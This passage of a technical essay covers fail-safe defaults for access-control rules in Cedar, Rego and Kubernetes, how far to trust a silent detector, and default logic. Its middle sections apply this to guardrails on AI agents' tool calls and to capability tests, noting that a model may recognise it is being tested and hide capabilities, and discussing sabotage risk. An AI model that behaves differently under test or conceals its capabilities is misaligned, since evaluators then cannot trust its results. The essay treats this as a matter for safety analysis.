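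The import has the opposite effect on a rule that denies an action if `not approved(lookup(input.user))`. The older behaviour silently drops the denial, and the import restores it. The import therefore makes some rules stricter and others more permissive, so a team that adopts it should repeat the audit.

For the orders database, a safer rule lists the values that make deletion acceptable:

```rego
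default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "delete"
    input.database.environment in {"development", "test"}
}
```

If the tag is missing, the second condition is undefined and the default applies. This version also catches a tag set to "prod" instead of "production", which the original rule would have let through.

#### Cedar

Cedar, which Amazon developed, has two protections that seem to rule out the problem. It denies every request that no `permit` policy grants, and any `forbid` policy that applies overrides every `permit`. The company's blocking rule looks like this:

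```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource)
when { resource.environment == "production" };
```

If the tag is missing, reading it causes an error. Cedar skips any policy that causes an error, so the `forbid` policy has no effect and the engineers' `permit` policy applies. Cedar returns Allow, with diagnostics that name the faulty policy. An application that reads only the decision will delete the database.

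Cedar's designers considered denying every request on which any policy produces an error. They rejected this because an application that worked with 100 policies might deny everything after someone added a faulty 101st. Applications can instead read the diagnostics and make their own decision. Version 4.11.0 of Cedar's core library still handles errors only by skipping the policy that failed.

The website One Cloud Please suggests that developers consider overriding an Allow if the response contains any errors. That would protect the orders database, but it would also bring back the problem of the 101st policy. A narrower option is to override an Allow only if one of the failed policies was a `forbid`, since a failed `permit` can only withhold access.

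It is better to prevent the error, but the usual way of doing so can hide the fault. Cedar provides a validator that warns developers when a policy reads an optional field without checking that the field exists. A developer might respond by adding that check:

```
when { resource has environment &&
       resource.environment == "production" };
```

This removes the error, but the condition is now false when the tag is missing, so Cedar still allows the deletion. It also no longer reports a problem. The repair that works makes the prohibition apply unless there is evidence against it:

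```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource)
unless { resource has environment &&
         ["development", "test"].contains(resource.environment) };
```

#### Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, an admission webhook is an outside service that the main server consults before it carries out a request. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the server waits ten seconds for an answer unless an administrator sets another limit. If the call fails, the `failurePolicy` setting determines whether the server rejects the request (`Fail`, the default) or lets it continue (`Ignore`). Vendors can choose the permissive setting for their customers. For example, KEDA is a tool that adjusts how many copies of a program run, and its *Admission Webhooks* for version 2.13 gives `Ignore` as the default.

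Even `Fail` does not protect the orders database, because it covers only calls that the server tries to make. Administrators often limit a webhook to certain namespaces, which are named groups of objects, by selecting on a label:

```yaml
namespaceSelector:
  matchExpressions:
  - key: environment
    operator: In
    values: ["production"]
```

If the database's namespace has no such label, the server never calls the webhook. Changing the operator to `NotIn` and listing "development" and "test" fixes this, because the server then calls the webhook for every other namespace, including those without the label. The webhook must also treat a missing label as a reason to block.

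Kubernetes can also check rules inside the server, without an outside service. Two details in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* affect what happens when data are missing. A deletion request contains no new object, so the rule has to read the label from `oldObject`. If it reads from `object`, which is null, every deletion causes an error, and `failurePolicy` determines whether all deletions are denied or allowed. Rules can also take their limits from a separate settings object. If that object is missing, the `Deny` option applies `failurePolicy`, so the request still goes ahead under `Ignore`.

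The rule itself can also be missing. In Kubernetes, administrators' policies are not active for a period during start-up, and a user with enough privileges can delete them later (Kubernetes, 2026). Version 1.36 introduced policies that the server loads from files before it accepts any requests, and this feature moved to beta in version 1.37, in August 2026.

### Rule engines and AI agents

Engineers now use rules like these to check the actions of AI agents. In December 2025, Amazon announced a preview of controls for its Bedrock AgentCore platform that check agents' tool calls against Cedar policies. A tool call is a language model's request to run a program or use a service, for example to delete a database. Ferrando's AgenticRV can hold a tool call while several monitors examine it. Whoever deploys it chooses whether to permit or block the call after a timeout or an inconclusive answer.

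In *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, Hong, She and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security and found that 85% contained no concrete policy that a program could enforce. Deterministic rules could enforce 74% of the requirements that benchmarks did specify, often by simple means. In tests on three benchmarks, such rules improved safety without making the agents less useful.

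These results are encouraging, but enforcing a requirement with a rule still depends on the data the rule reads. In an example from Hong and colleagues, an airline's agent is not allowed to help with a booking once any part of the flight has been flown. If a programmer writes this as "block if any segment is marked as flown", a segment with a blank status does not block the request. "Allow if every segment is marked as not flown" does block it, but allows a request when the booking's list of segments failed to load, because the condition is trivially true of an empty list. A sound version would also require the list to be complete.

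### Fail-safe defaults

The general principle behind these repairs is fail-safe defaults, one of the design principles for secure systems that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965.

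Their argument also explains the difference between the two rules for Service F. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which people report, but a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let someone in unnoticed.

Denying by default is not enough to satisfy the principle. Cedar denies by default and still allows the deletion of the orders database, because the default applies only to requests that no permission covers. The company had given its engineers a broad permission and relied on an exception to limit it, so when the exception no longer applied, the permission still allowed the deletion. Designers therefore need to apply the principle to exceptions as well, either by writing the limit into the permission or by making the exception apply when its data are missing.

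### Research on missing attributes

People can also remove data on purpose. OASIS warns about a policy that grants access unless the applicant is a credit risk. If the applicant uses privacy controls to withhold the credit-risk attribute, or the server that stores it is unavailable, the policy could grant access that it should have refused.

Access-control researchers have studied this problem formally. In *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (2006), Michael Tschantz and Shriram Krishnamurthi compared policy languages partly by what happens when a request gains information. They called a language safe if an incomplete request never receives access that the complete request would not. In *PTaCL* (2012), Jason Crampton and Charles Morisset examined how users could gain access by hiding attributes, and how to restrict a policy language to prevent it.

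In *On Missing Attributes in Access Control* (2015), Crampton, Morisset and Nicola Zannone showed that when attributes are missing, XACML can produce a set of possible decisions that differs from the decisions the missing values could actually lead to. Suppose one rule permits an action if the environment is "test" and another permits it if the environment is anything else. The action is permitted for every possible value. But if the environment tag is missing and both rules require it, each rule is Indeterminate, and a deny-biased enforcement point blocks the action. They proposed evaluating the request under the values that the missing attributes might have. This is more accurate, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of missing attributes.

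### The missing-data property

This work leads to a property that a reviewer can check: removing data must never turn a denial into a permission.

Let *R* be the facts in a record and *S* the facts that remain after some are lost, so that *S* ⊆ *R*. If the filter denies an action given *R*, it must also deny the action given *S*. Equivalently, if it permits the action given *S*, it must permit it given every record *R* that contains *S*. The company's original rule violates this requirement because it permits the deletion when there is no tag and denies it once someone adds "production".

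A sound guard allows an action only if the action is acceptable in every world that fits the evidence. Losing a fact never rules out a world, so it can't make a sound guard allow an action that it would otherwise have blocked.

Removing one field at a time from complete records can miss failures that occur only when several fields are missing. Suppose the orders database has both a production tag and a legal hold, either of which blocks deletion. If only one is missing, the other still blocks deletion. The filter permits deletion only when both are missing, which might happen if a single server stores them.

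A rule can also violate the property when a field can hold several values. If a database is tagged "test" and "production" and the second tag is lost, the rule that accepts "test" will allow the deletion. This can't happen if the system allows only one environment tag per database or can confirm that the list of tags is complete.

The property alone doesn't make a filter safe. A filter that permits everything satisfies it, because it has no denials to lose. So reviewers also need to confirm that the filter blocks known hazards when its data are complete. The property also doesn't protect against false data, such as the stray signal at Fort Totten.

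### When the property is too strict

Sometimes a missing entry is informative. If a court lifts the legal hold on a database and a clerk deletes the entry for that hold, the filter should then permit deletion of the database. The property would forbid this, because it does not distinguish between an entry someone withdrew and one the system lost. The company can record "no hold" as a dated fact, or declare the register of holds complete and exempt it from the property.

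A rule that blocks actions when data are missing can also block the actions that would restore the data. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a webhook that rejects new programs without a certain label, but its own program lacks the label. When the machine it runs on fails, the webhook blocks its own move to another machine. The blog post *kyverno killed my api server. again* (zwindler, 2026) describes a similar deadlock. A Kubernetes server would not create a network setting until a policy service called Kyverno approved it, but the server could not reach Kyverno until that setting existed. The server crashed and restarted repeatedly.

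Recovery actions like these need a separate route that does not depend on the missing data. Kubernetes' documentation recommends excluding a webhook's own namespace from its checks, and gives an example of a "breakglass" condition that lets specially authorised users bypass a webhook. Each route is also a way around the filter, so the company should keep it narrow and record every use.

Finally, a company doesn't have to apply the property to each component. Some webhooks modify requests, for example by adding a missing label, before others check them. Kubernetes recommends letting the modifying webhooks fail open and then checking the final result. If a modifying webhook is down, requests that already comply can continue, and the final check rejects the rest. The modifying webhook violates the property, but the whole system can still satisfy it if the final check fails closed.

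## Working out how much a silent detector tells you

A rule can pass every step of the audit even though its detector can cover the right place, work normally and still miss a hazard. The weight a filter should give a "nothing found" report depends on how often the detector returns that report when a hazard is present and how often it does so when there is none.

For most detectors, silence is evidence that there is no hazard, although people often answer such reports with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The probability of a hazard before a check is a weighted average of the probability after an alarm and the probability after silence, so if an alarm raises the probability, silence has to lower it. As Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, points out, the drop may be tiny, because its size depends on how likely a hazard was to set off the alarm.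 The slogan is strictly true only of a detector that is equally likely to stay silent whether or not there is a hazard.

### The odds after silence

A detector's miss rate, *m*, is the share of real hazards it fails to report. Its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless actions it reports as hazards.

Suppose that a filter checks *N* actions and that a share *p* of them are hazardous. The detector is silent on *N* × *p* × *m* hazardous actions and on *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) harmless ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of a hazard when the detector is silent:

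odds after silence = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *m* / (1 − *f*)

The first fraction is the prior odds of a hazard, before the check. The second is the likelihood ratio of silence. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 makes a hazard very unlikely.

Take a million actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is hazardous, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Detector | Hazardous actions it is silent on | Harmless actions it is silent on | Risk after silence |
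|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of hazards | 100 | 949,050 | 1.05 in 10,000 |
| Misses 50% of hazards | 500 | 949,050 | 5.3 in 10,000 |
| Dead, never raises an alarm | 1,000 | 999,000 | 10 in 10,000 |

Silence from the first detector cuts the risk to about a tenth of what it was, silence from the second cuts it roughly in half, and silence from the dead one leaves it unchanged. When a detector dies, its miss rate rises to 100% and its false-alarm rate falls to zero. Changing only the miss rate and leaving the false-alarm rate at 5% gives a risk of 10.5 in 10,000, which wrongly implies that silence makes a hazard slightly more likely.

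The risk that remains after a detector stays silent depends on how common hazards are as well as on the detector. If 1 action in 10 is hazardous, silence from the detector with a 10% miss rate leaves a risk of about 116 in 10,000. A supplier can measure a detector's miss and false-alarm rates in advance, but can't promise a customer a specific risk after silence without knowing how common hazards are where the customer will use it.

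False alarms barely change how much you can infer from a detector's silence, but they make an alarm much weaker evidence. In the example, the first detector raises 50,850 alarms, and only 900 of them, about 1 in 57, are real. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them, and then the combined miss rate of the detector and staff is much higher than 10%.

### Allowing for a detector that may be dead

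The table assumes that the designer knows whether the detector is working. Suppose it is off 1% of the time and the filter cannot detect this. For a detector that misses 10% of hazards, the average miss rate rises only to 10.9%. For one that misses 1 hazard in 1,000, it rises to about 1.1%, and the risk after silence is eleven times what the detector's test results imply. Checking for outages is therefore most useful with the best detectors.

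An outage can last for months. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, uses classifiers to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. These classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The absence of blocks in those exchanges was no evidence about what they contained, however well the classifiers performed elsewhere.

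False alarms show that a detector is still running. If a detector normally raises an alarm on about 5% of actions, the chance that it stays silent through 100 unrelated actions is under 1%, so a silence that long is a good reason to test it. A detector with almost no false alarms doesn't give this sign, so its owner has to test it with known hazards from time to time.

### Arguments from ignorance

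Logicians call the step from "nobody has shown that *p*" to "*p* is false" an argument from ignorance, and textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended this view to other supposed fallacies, such as circular reasoning, arguing that their strength also depends on content. The argument "No alarm, so no hazard" has the same form in every row of the table above, but it is good in the first row and worthless in the last.

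The standard worthless case is Bertrand Russell's teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small for any telescope to find. Astronomers would see nothing whether or not the teapot existed, so seeing nothing is no reason to doubt it. (There are other reasons to doubt it, but they belong in the prior.)

Douglas Walton, who studied how people argue in everyday life, thought it reasonable to conclude that something is absent when a search thorough enough to have found it turns up nothing. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, raises problems with Walton's work but offers a presumptive version of the argument, whose conclusion stands until contrary evidence arrives. Such arguments need the epistemic closure principle, which *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* states as "if p were true, then p would be known to be true". For a filter, this becomes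 "if there were a hazard, the detector would have reported it". Taken literally, that requires a miss rate of zero, which no real sensor has. The odds formula is more useful because it counts an imperfect search as partial evidence.

The same paper presents arguments from ignorance that are convincing even where the closure principle need not hold. The presumption of innocence is a plausible example. A court acquits a defendant whose guilt the prosecution has failed to prove, although everyone knows that some guilty people leave no proof. The acquittal follows from a rule about who should get the benefit of the doubt. A company can adopt a similar rule for its filter and allow any action it has no evidence against. But it would have to defend the rule by comparing the harm from wrongly allowing actions with the harm from wrongly blocking them, and it shouldn't log those it allows this way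 as "checked, no hazard".

The philosopher of science Elliott Sober distinguishes whether an observation is evidence from how strong that evidence is, which he measures by the likelihood ratio. He discusses a fishing net that lets small fish through. A catch with no small fish is no evidence about whether the lake has any, no matter how large the catch is or how many times the same net is cast. Similarly, if a filter's detector can't register a certain kind of hazard, a year of silence is no more evidence that the hazard is absent than a minute of silence.

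In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence counts as evidence only when people strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the distant past use missing evidence all the time, though most traces of it have vanished. Brewer thinks they are right to do so because a missing trace leads them to investigate related hypotheses, such as whether the trace would have survived. The odds formula already allows weak silence to count for a little. Brewer adds that an unexpected silence is also a reason to find out why the detector might have missed something.

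### Estimating the miss rate from tests

To work out how much a detector's silence tells you, you need to know its miss rate. Engineers usually estimate this by testing the detector on known hazards and counting the misses. If it catches all 300 hazards in a test, its miss rate is probably low but not necessarily zero.

If the true miss rate is *m* and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which that chance falls to 5%. For 300 trials it is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. In other words, a detector that missed 1% of hazards would get through 300 trials without a miss only about one time in twenty. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials:

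| Trials, all without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the engineers fix that miss, they need new hazards for the next test. They have fitted the detector to the original 300, so a perfect score on those no longer supports a 1% bound. Three hundred frames from one video don't count as 300 trials, because a detector that recognises the object in one frame will probably recognise it in the next.

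The bound covers only hazards like those in the test. Suppose all 300 were pedestrians at crossings, but 1 in 10 hazards on the road is a person crossing elsewhere, and the detector misses all of these. The overall miss rate could then be 10.9%. At that rate, with the prior and false-alarm rate used above, the risk after silence is about 1.15 in 10,000, compared with the upper bound of 0.1 in 10,000 calculated from the test.

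More trials of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Splitting the 300 trials evenly over ten kinds of hazard would have exposed it, but a clean result would then bound the miss rate for each kind only at 9.5%. A kind that nobody thought of gets no trials, so the tests can't rule out any miss rate for it, even 100%. Statistics can't close this gap, because it depends on how well the designers have listed the ways things can go wrong. The gap is wider if the filter faces an attacker, who will look for the kind of hazard the detector misses most often.

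### Adding a second detector

An obvious remedy is to add a second detector and allow an action only if both are silent. If each misses 10% of hazards and the misses are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first lets through, and together they miss 1%. If they always miss the same hazards, together they still miss 10%. In general:

joint miss rate = miss rate of the first × miss rate of the second on hazards the first has missed

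Testing each detector separately doesn't measure the last term, which is the one that matters. Suppose two cameras miss every hazard in fog, and 9% of hazards occur in fog. In clear weather, each camera independently misses 1.1% of hazards. Each camera then misses 10% of hazards overall, so a designer who multiplies the two rates expects both cameras to miss 1% of hazards. They actually both miss 9%, nearly all of them in fog.

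After both detectors stay silent, the risk in the running example is about 0.11 in 10,000 if they are independent and 1.05 in 10,000 if they are identical. In the second case, the extra detector takes resources to run but provides no further evidence.

Detectors often share a cause of failure. Two sensors may draw power from one supply, two classifiers may have learned from the same examples, and two rules may read the same blank field. Running both detectors on the same 300 hazards and counting the hazards both miss removes the need to assume that their misses are independent. If there are no joint misses, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is again about 1%, for hazards and conditions like those in the test. A test using only hazards recorded on clear days would not reveal joint misses caused by fog.

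### "No sign" and "ruled out" in capability tests

Companies that develop large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Here the test is the detector and the capability is the hazard. If the test is silent, a developer can write "we found no sign of this capability", but to write "we can rule this capability out" it also needs a prior and a miss rate, because that is a claim about how likely the capability is given the silence.

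The prior can be high. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of having the capability, based on how its predecessor did. If the tests have a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4%. With a 50% miss rate, it lowers it only to 18%. For an earlier model with a prior of 5%, a clean result at that same 50% miss rate would have left a chance of under 3%. So as models improve, the same negative results on the same tests can give a developer less and less reason to feel reassured.

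Testers also can't measure the miss rate as described above, because there aren't 300 models known to have the capability. They can check that human experts can solve the tasks, but that doesn't show whether the testers have drawn out everything a model can do. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its earlier tests lacked basic techniques for this, such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

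A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common, and models' covert capabilities stronger, than the company believes. Either would affect many tests at once, like the fog. The report rates it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about, meaning that they generally pursue goals their developers did not intend. Four lines of evidence support this, including experience with earlier models and a direct assessment of the current ones. Alone, each supports a rating no stronger than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they would not all mislead for the same reason.

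### What developers did when they could not rule a capability out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In October 2024, the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which it said "may miss emerging risks". It began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold, and stronger protections for any model without one. This applies the strict rule from the railway crossing to a whole model instead of a single action.

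The rule mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but it applied them anyway. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team later wrote that, because the model had done better on tests, the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that it would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. The protections included classifiers that block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of protection, and said it could remove the new measures if further tests put the model below the threshold.

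OpenAI did something similar two months later. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that its ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the product as having "High" capability and activated the matching safeguards. These included flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review, according to Fortune (2025).

The announcements in those two cases don't make clear whether the precaution was necessary, but in a third case the answer is known. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter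 security requirements, and extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including training.

OpenAI also looked for better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers during training, so the score might have been a false alarm. The company therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. When experts had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, it broke into both. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model was at the Critical level. The company released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

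Treating "cannot rule out" as "no" would have been a mistake with Astra. But OpenAI already had strong preliminary results when it used the phrase, so the case is weak evidence about models whose tests find nothing.

### The framework now in force

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out" the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though its policy required one only for models that crossed the threshold.

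Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers give a "strong argument" that a given catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. For sabotage by AI systems, the argument can at first rest largely on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes "harder to rule out", the argument will probably also need internal restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how the models tend to behave.

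Asking for an argument has an advantage over a fixed list of tests, because the developer has to explain why its tests would have found the capability. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because a developer that paused alone might let less careful competitors take the lead. It promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or better ones, publish regular risk reports, and delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Under the earlier policy, failing to show that a model was far enough below a threshold triggered stronger protections, whereas the consequence now depends more on the company's judgement of the argument.

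That judgement is already difficult for biological and chemical weapons. In the system card for Mythos 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the same conclusion about the next model, Mythos 5.1, and pointed out that it depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such studies are slow and expensive to repeat, and a small one can easily miss a real effect.

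## Deciding which missing facts may be read as false

A designer can use a detector's miss rate to judge how far to trust it when it reports nothing. But a rule-based filter works with facts instead of probabilities, so someone has to decide in advance which missing facts it may record as "false" and which it must leave as "unknown". Logicians have proposed several ways of deciding this since the 1970s, and each produces a different filter.

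### Two valves and a contradiction

Reiter gave the closed-world assumption a formal definition. Let DB be a record together with its rules, and write DB ⊢ P(c) if "c has property P" follows from it. The closed-world reader then works from a larger record:

DB ∪ { ¬P(c) : DB ⊬ P(c) }

If a basic statement does not follow from the record, its negation is added to the record. Every property then either holds or fails for every object.

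The definition depends on everything that follows from the record, not only on what people typed into it. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* describes a travel system that assumes customers live in Palo Alto unless it can infer another home town. An empty home-town field is not enough for that assumption, because the system might have a record of where a customer's employer is and a rule that employees live in the same city. Similarly, a guard that looks for the entry "drum 7 is flammable" also has to apply the rule that all acetone is flammable, because the record may list drum 7's contents as acetone.

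Even a correct implementation can produce a contradiction when the record contains an "or". Suppose two valves feed one pipe, and a technician may cut the pipe only if both are shut. A meter shows liquid flowing, so the log contains the statement "valve A or valve B is open". Neither "A is open" nor "B is open" follows from that statement, so the closed-world reader adds that both valves are shut, which contradicts the log.

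In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a full theorem prover could derive both that the technician may cut the pipe and that he may not. A simpler guard would query the log about each valve separately, get "shut" both times and permit the cut. This is a worse mistake than approving Service F, because here the log contained enough information to refuse. The log leaves only three possibilities (only A open, only B open, or both open), and cutting the pipe is dangerous in all of them. An open-world reader can't determine which valve is open, but it keeps the "or" statement and can refuse on that basis.

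Reiter proved that the contradiction cannot arise in a consistent Horn database, where every statement is a plain fact, a rule with a single positive conclusion, or a pure prohibition. Reviewers can therefore look for statements with an "or" between positive claims. A classifier that reports "a person or a road sign" produces such a statement. If neither property is recorded separately and both are read as false, the object is neither a person nor a road sign, which contradicts the report. A consistent Horn database can still lead to false conclusions. The record for Service F was consistent when the closed-world reader wrongly concluded that the service had no incident note.

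### Negation as failure

To apply Reiter's definition, a program has to establish that no proof exists. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described a procedure for this, in which the program infers "not P" once every possible proof of P has failed. He justified it by treating the rules as complete definitions. Take a guard with two rules:

```
hazard(R) ← smoke(R)
hazard(R) ← flood(R)
```

Taken literally, these rules mean that a room is hazardous if it has smoke or flooding. In Clark's "completed" database, that "if" becomes "if and only if", so a gas leak alone doesn't make a room hazardous.

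Poole, Mackworth and Goebel point out in *Computational Intelligence* that if a property has no rules or facts, its completion makes it false of everything. Suppose a programmer writes "do not enter a radioactive room" and plans to connect the radiation meter later. Until then, the guard treats every room as free of radiation, and a reviewer who sees the prohibition in the rule file gets the impression that someone has dealt with the danger.

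The search for a proof must also end. Suppose a room counts as contaminated if a neighbouring room is contaminated, and rooms 1 and 2 are neighbours. A simple logic program that checks room 1 will check room 2, then room 1 again, without end. Under Reiter's definition both rooms are clean, because no proof of contamination exists. The program never reaches that conclusion, so the guard's output depends on its timeout setting.

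### Defaults that conflict

The closed-world assumption treats all missing facts alike. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a more flexible system, published in a journal the following year, in which designers can write separate assumptions for separate subjects. A default rule has a prerequisite *a*, one or more justifications *b*, and a consequent *g*, in the terminology of *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning*:

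a : b₁, …, bₙ / g

If you believe *a*, and none of your beliefs contradicts any of the justifications, you conclude *g*.

Imagine a guard that controls a fire-suppression system in a data centre. The system puts out fires by flooding a corridor with carbon dioxide, which can suffocate people, so the guard permits a release only if the corridor is clear of people. Its designer writes the default "a corridor is normally clear":

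corridor(x) : clear(x) / clear(x)

If the record shows only that C is a corridor, the guard infers that C is clear and permits the release. If a camera then reports a person there, ¬clear(C) enters the record, the justification fails, and the guard retracts that inference.

A colleague knows that people fill the corridors when one shift replaces another, and adds a default for that:

shift_change(x) : ¬clear(x) / ¬clear(x)

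During a shift change in C, with no camera report, either default can apply, but each one blocks the other. Reiter's logic therefore allows two sets of beliefs, which he called extensions:

| Default applied | Beliefs about C | Verdict on the release |
|---|---|---|
| A corridor is normally clear | Corridor, shift change, clear | Permit |
| A corridor is normally occupied at a shift change | Corridor, shift change, not clear | Block |

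Formally, an extension E is the smallest set that contains the known facts, everything that follows from its own members, and the consequent of every default whose prerequisite is in the set and whose justifications E does not contradict. Both sets in the table qualify, and the logic gives no basis for choosing between them.

A guard that computes only one extension may change its verdict when someone reorders the rule file. Reiter noticed this dependence on order in his earlier paper and called it "clearly unacceptable". A cautious guard permits the release only if the corridor is clear in every extension, so it blocks the release here. It also has to check that at least one extension exists. A badly written default, such as one that assumes a corridor is clear in order to conclude that it isn't, can result in no extensions, and the guard would then permit the release because "clear in every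 extension" is vacuously true.

Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, found that defaults which look reasonable in isolation can interact to produce anomalous conclusions. Their remedy was to rewrite the rules, in some cases with extra justifications. For the corridor, the rewritten default might be:

corridor(x) : clear(x) ∧ ¬shift_change(x) / clear(x)

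When the shift change is on record, only the blocking default applies, so the conflict is gone. But the repair makes the verdict depend on a second fact that may be missing. If somebody forgot to enter the shift change, nothing contradicts the new justification, and the guard releases the gas.

### Why a withdrawable conclusion is a poor licence

Even without a conflict, the corridor default has a deeper problem. The guard permits a release into a corridor nobody has checked, because most corridors are usually empty.

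Reiter thought that conclusions drawn by default are best viewed as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. In his travel example, a consultant assumes that a customer starts from Palo Alto, plans the whole trip and then learns that the customer starts from Los Angeles. The consultant must then discard at least the first leg of the plan. Reiter suggested storing each conclusion with the defaults that support it, so that the program can find and delete whatever depended on a mistaken assumption.

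Withdrawing a conclusion works for a trip that nobody has taken yet. If the camera reports a person in corridor C a second after the release, the guard can delete "C is clear" and "release permitted" from its memory, but the carbon dioxide is already in the corridor. The withdrawal protects people only if it comes before the action or if someone can undo the action.

The corridor default is therefore reasonable for planning a delivery robot's route, since the robot can turn round if it meets someone, but not for releasing gas. Reiter's bookkeeping could help a guard distinguish the two uses. If each permission comes with a list of the defaults it depends on, the guard can refuse irreversible actions unless that list is empty.

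### Programs with two negations

Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, put default and strong negation into one rule language. In their notation, `not p` means that p has not been shown, and `¬p` means that p is false. The conclusions of a program form an answer set. To test whether a candidate set qualifies:

1. Delete every rule that contains `not p` for some p in the set.
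2. Delete the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules.
3. Find the smallest set of conclusions that satisfies what is left. If it matches the candidate, the candidate is an answer set.

For a program with a single answer set, the answer to the question p is "yes" if the set contains p, "no" if it contains ¬p, and "unknown" if it contains neither. In *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, Lierler (2024) interprets "unknown" to mean that p is true in some of the situations the reasoner considers possible and false in others.

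Gelfond and Lifschitz illustrated this with a one-rule program, which looks like this with a guard's vocabulary in place of their letters:

```
¬hazard ← not alarm
```

The only answer set is {¬hazard}. The program answers "no" when asked whether there is a hazard, even though it answers "unknown" when asked whether an alarm has sounded. A designer should therefore not assume that a guard that can return "unknown" will return it where it matters.

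The closed-world assumption becomes a rule that a designer can write for one predicate and omit for another:

```
¬p ← not p
```

A guard can include a rule that makes "approved" false when it is missing, and have no such rule for "occupied". Without the rule, p is unknown when neither p nor ¬p is present. Gelfond and Lifschitz's earlier language, from 1988, had only default negation, so a missing p meant that p was false. The same list of facts can therefore change its meaning when a team moves it from one kind of engine to the other.

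The closure rule needs care even where it causes no contradiction. Gelfond and Lifschitz also allowed rules with "or" in the conclusion. If the valve log is written as "A is open or B is open" and both valves have closure rules, the program has two answer sets, one with A open and B shut, the other with A shut and B open. Neither has both valves open, although the flow meter is consistent with that. A technician who finds A open and shuts it would wrongly conclude that the pipe is safe to cut. Without the closure rules, the answer sets are "A is open" and "B is open", and the other valve stays unknown in each.

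Rules in this language also work in only one direction. Suppose a program contains "if the valve is not shut, gas flows" and "gas is not flowing". In classical logic, it follows that the valve is shut. The program returns "unknown", because it has no rule for concluding anything about the valve. Here the missing inference leads to an unnecessary question, but it could also hide a hazard, so designers have to write a separate rule for each direction they need.

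An ordinary rule engine can imitate strong negation. Gelfond and Lifschitz noted that a simple preprocessor can remove strong negation from a program. In practice, a team can store "occupied" and "known empty" as separate properties and reject any record that gives a corridor both.

### Attaching a competence condition

Between closing a predicate outright and leaving it open, a designer can close it only while the detector is fit to find what it is looking for. The published example is the rule about glasses at the railway crossing, from Schweimeier and Schroeder:

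```
¬train ← not train, wear_glasses
```

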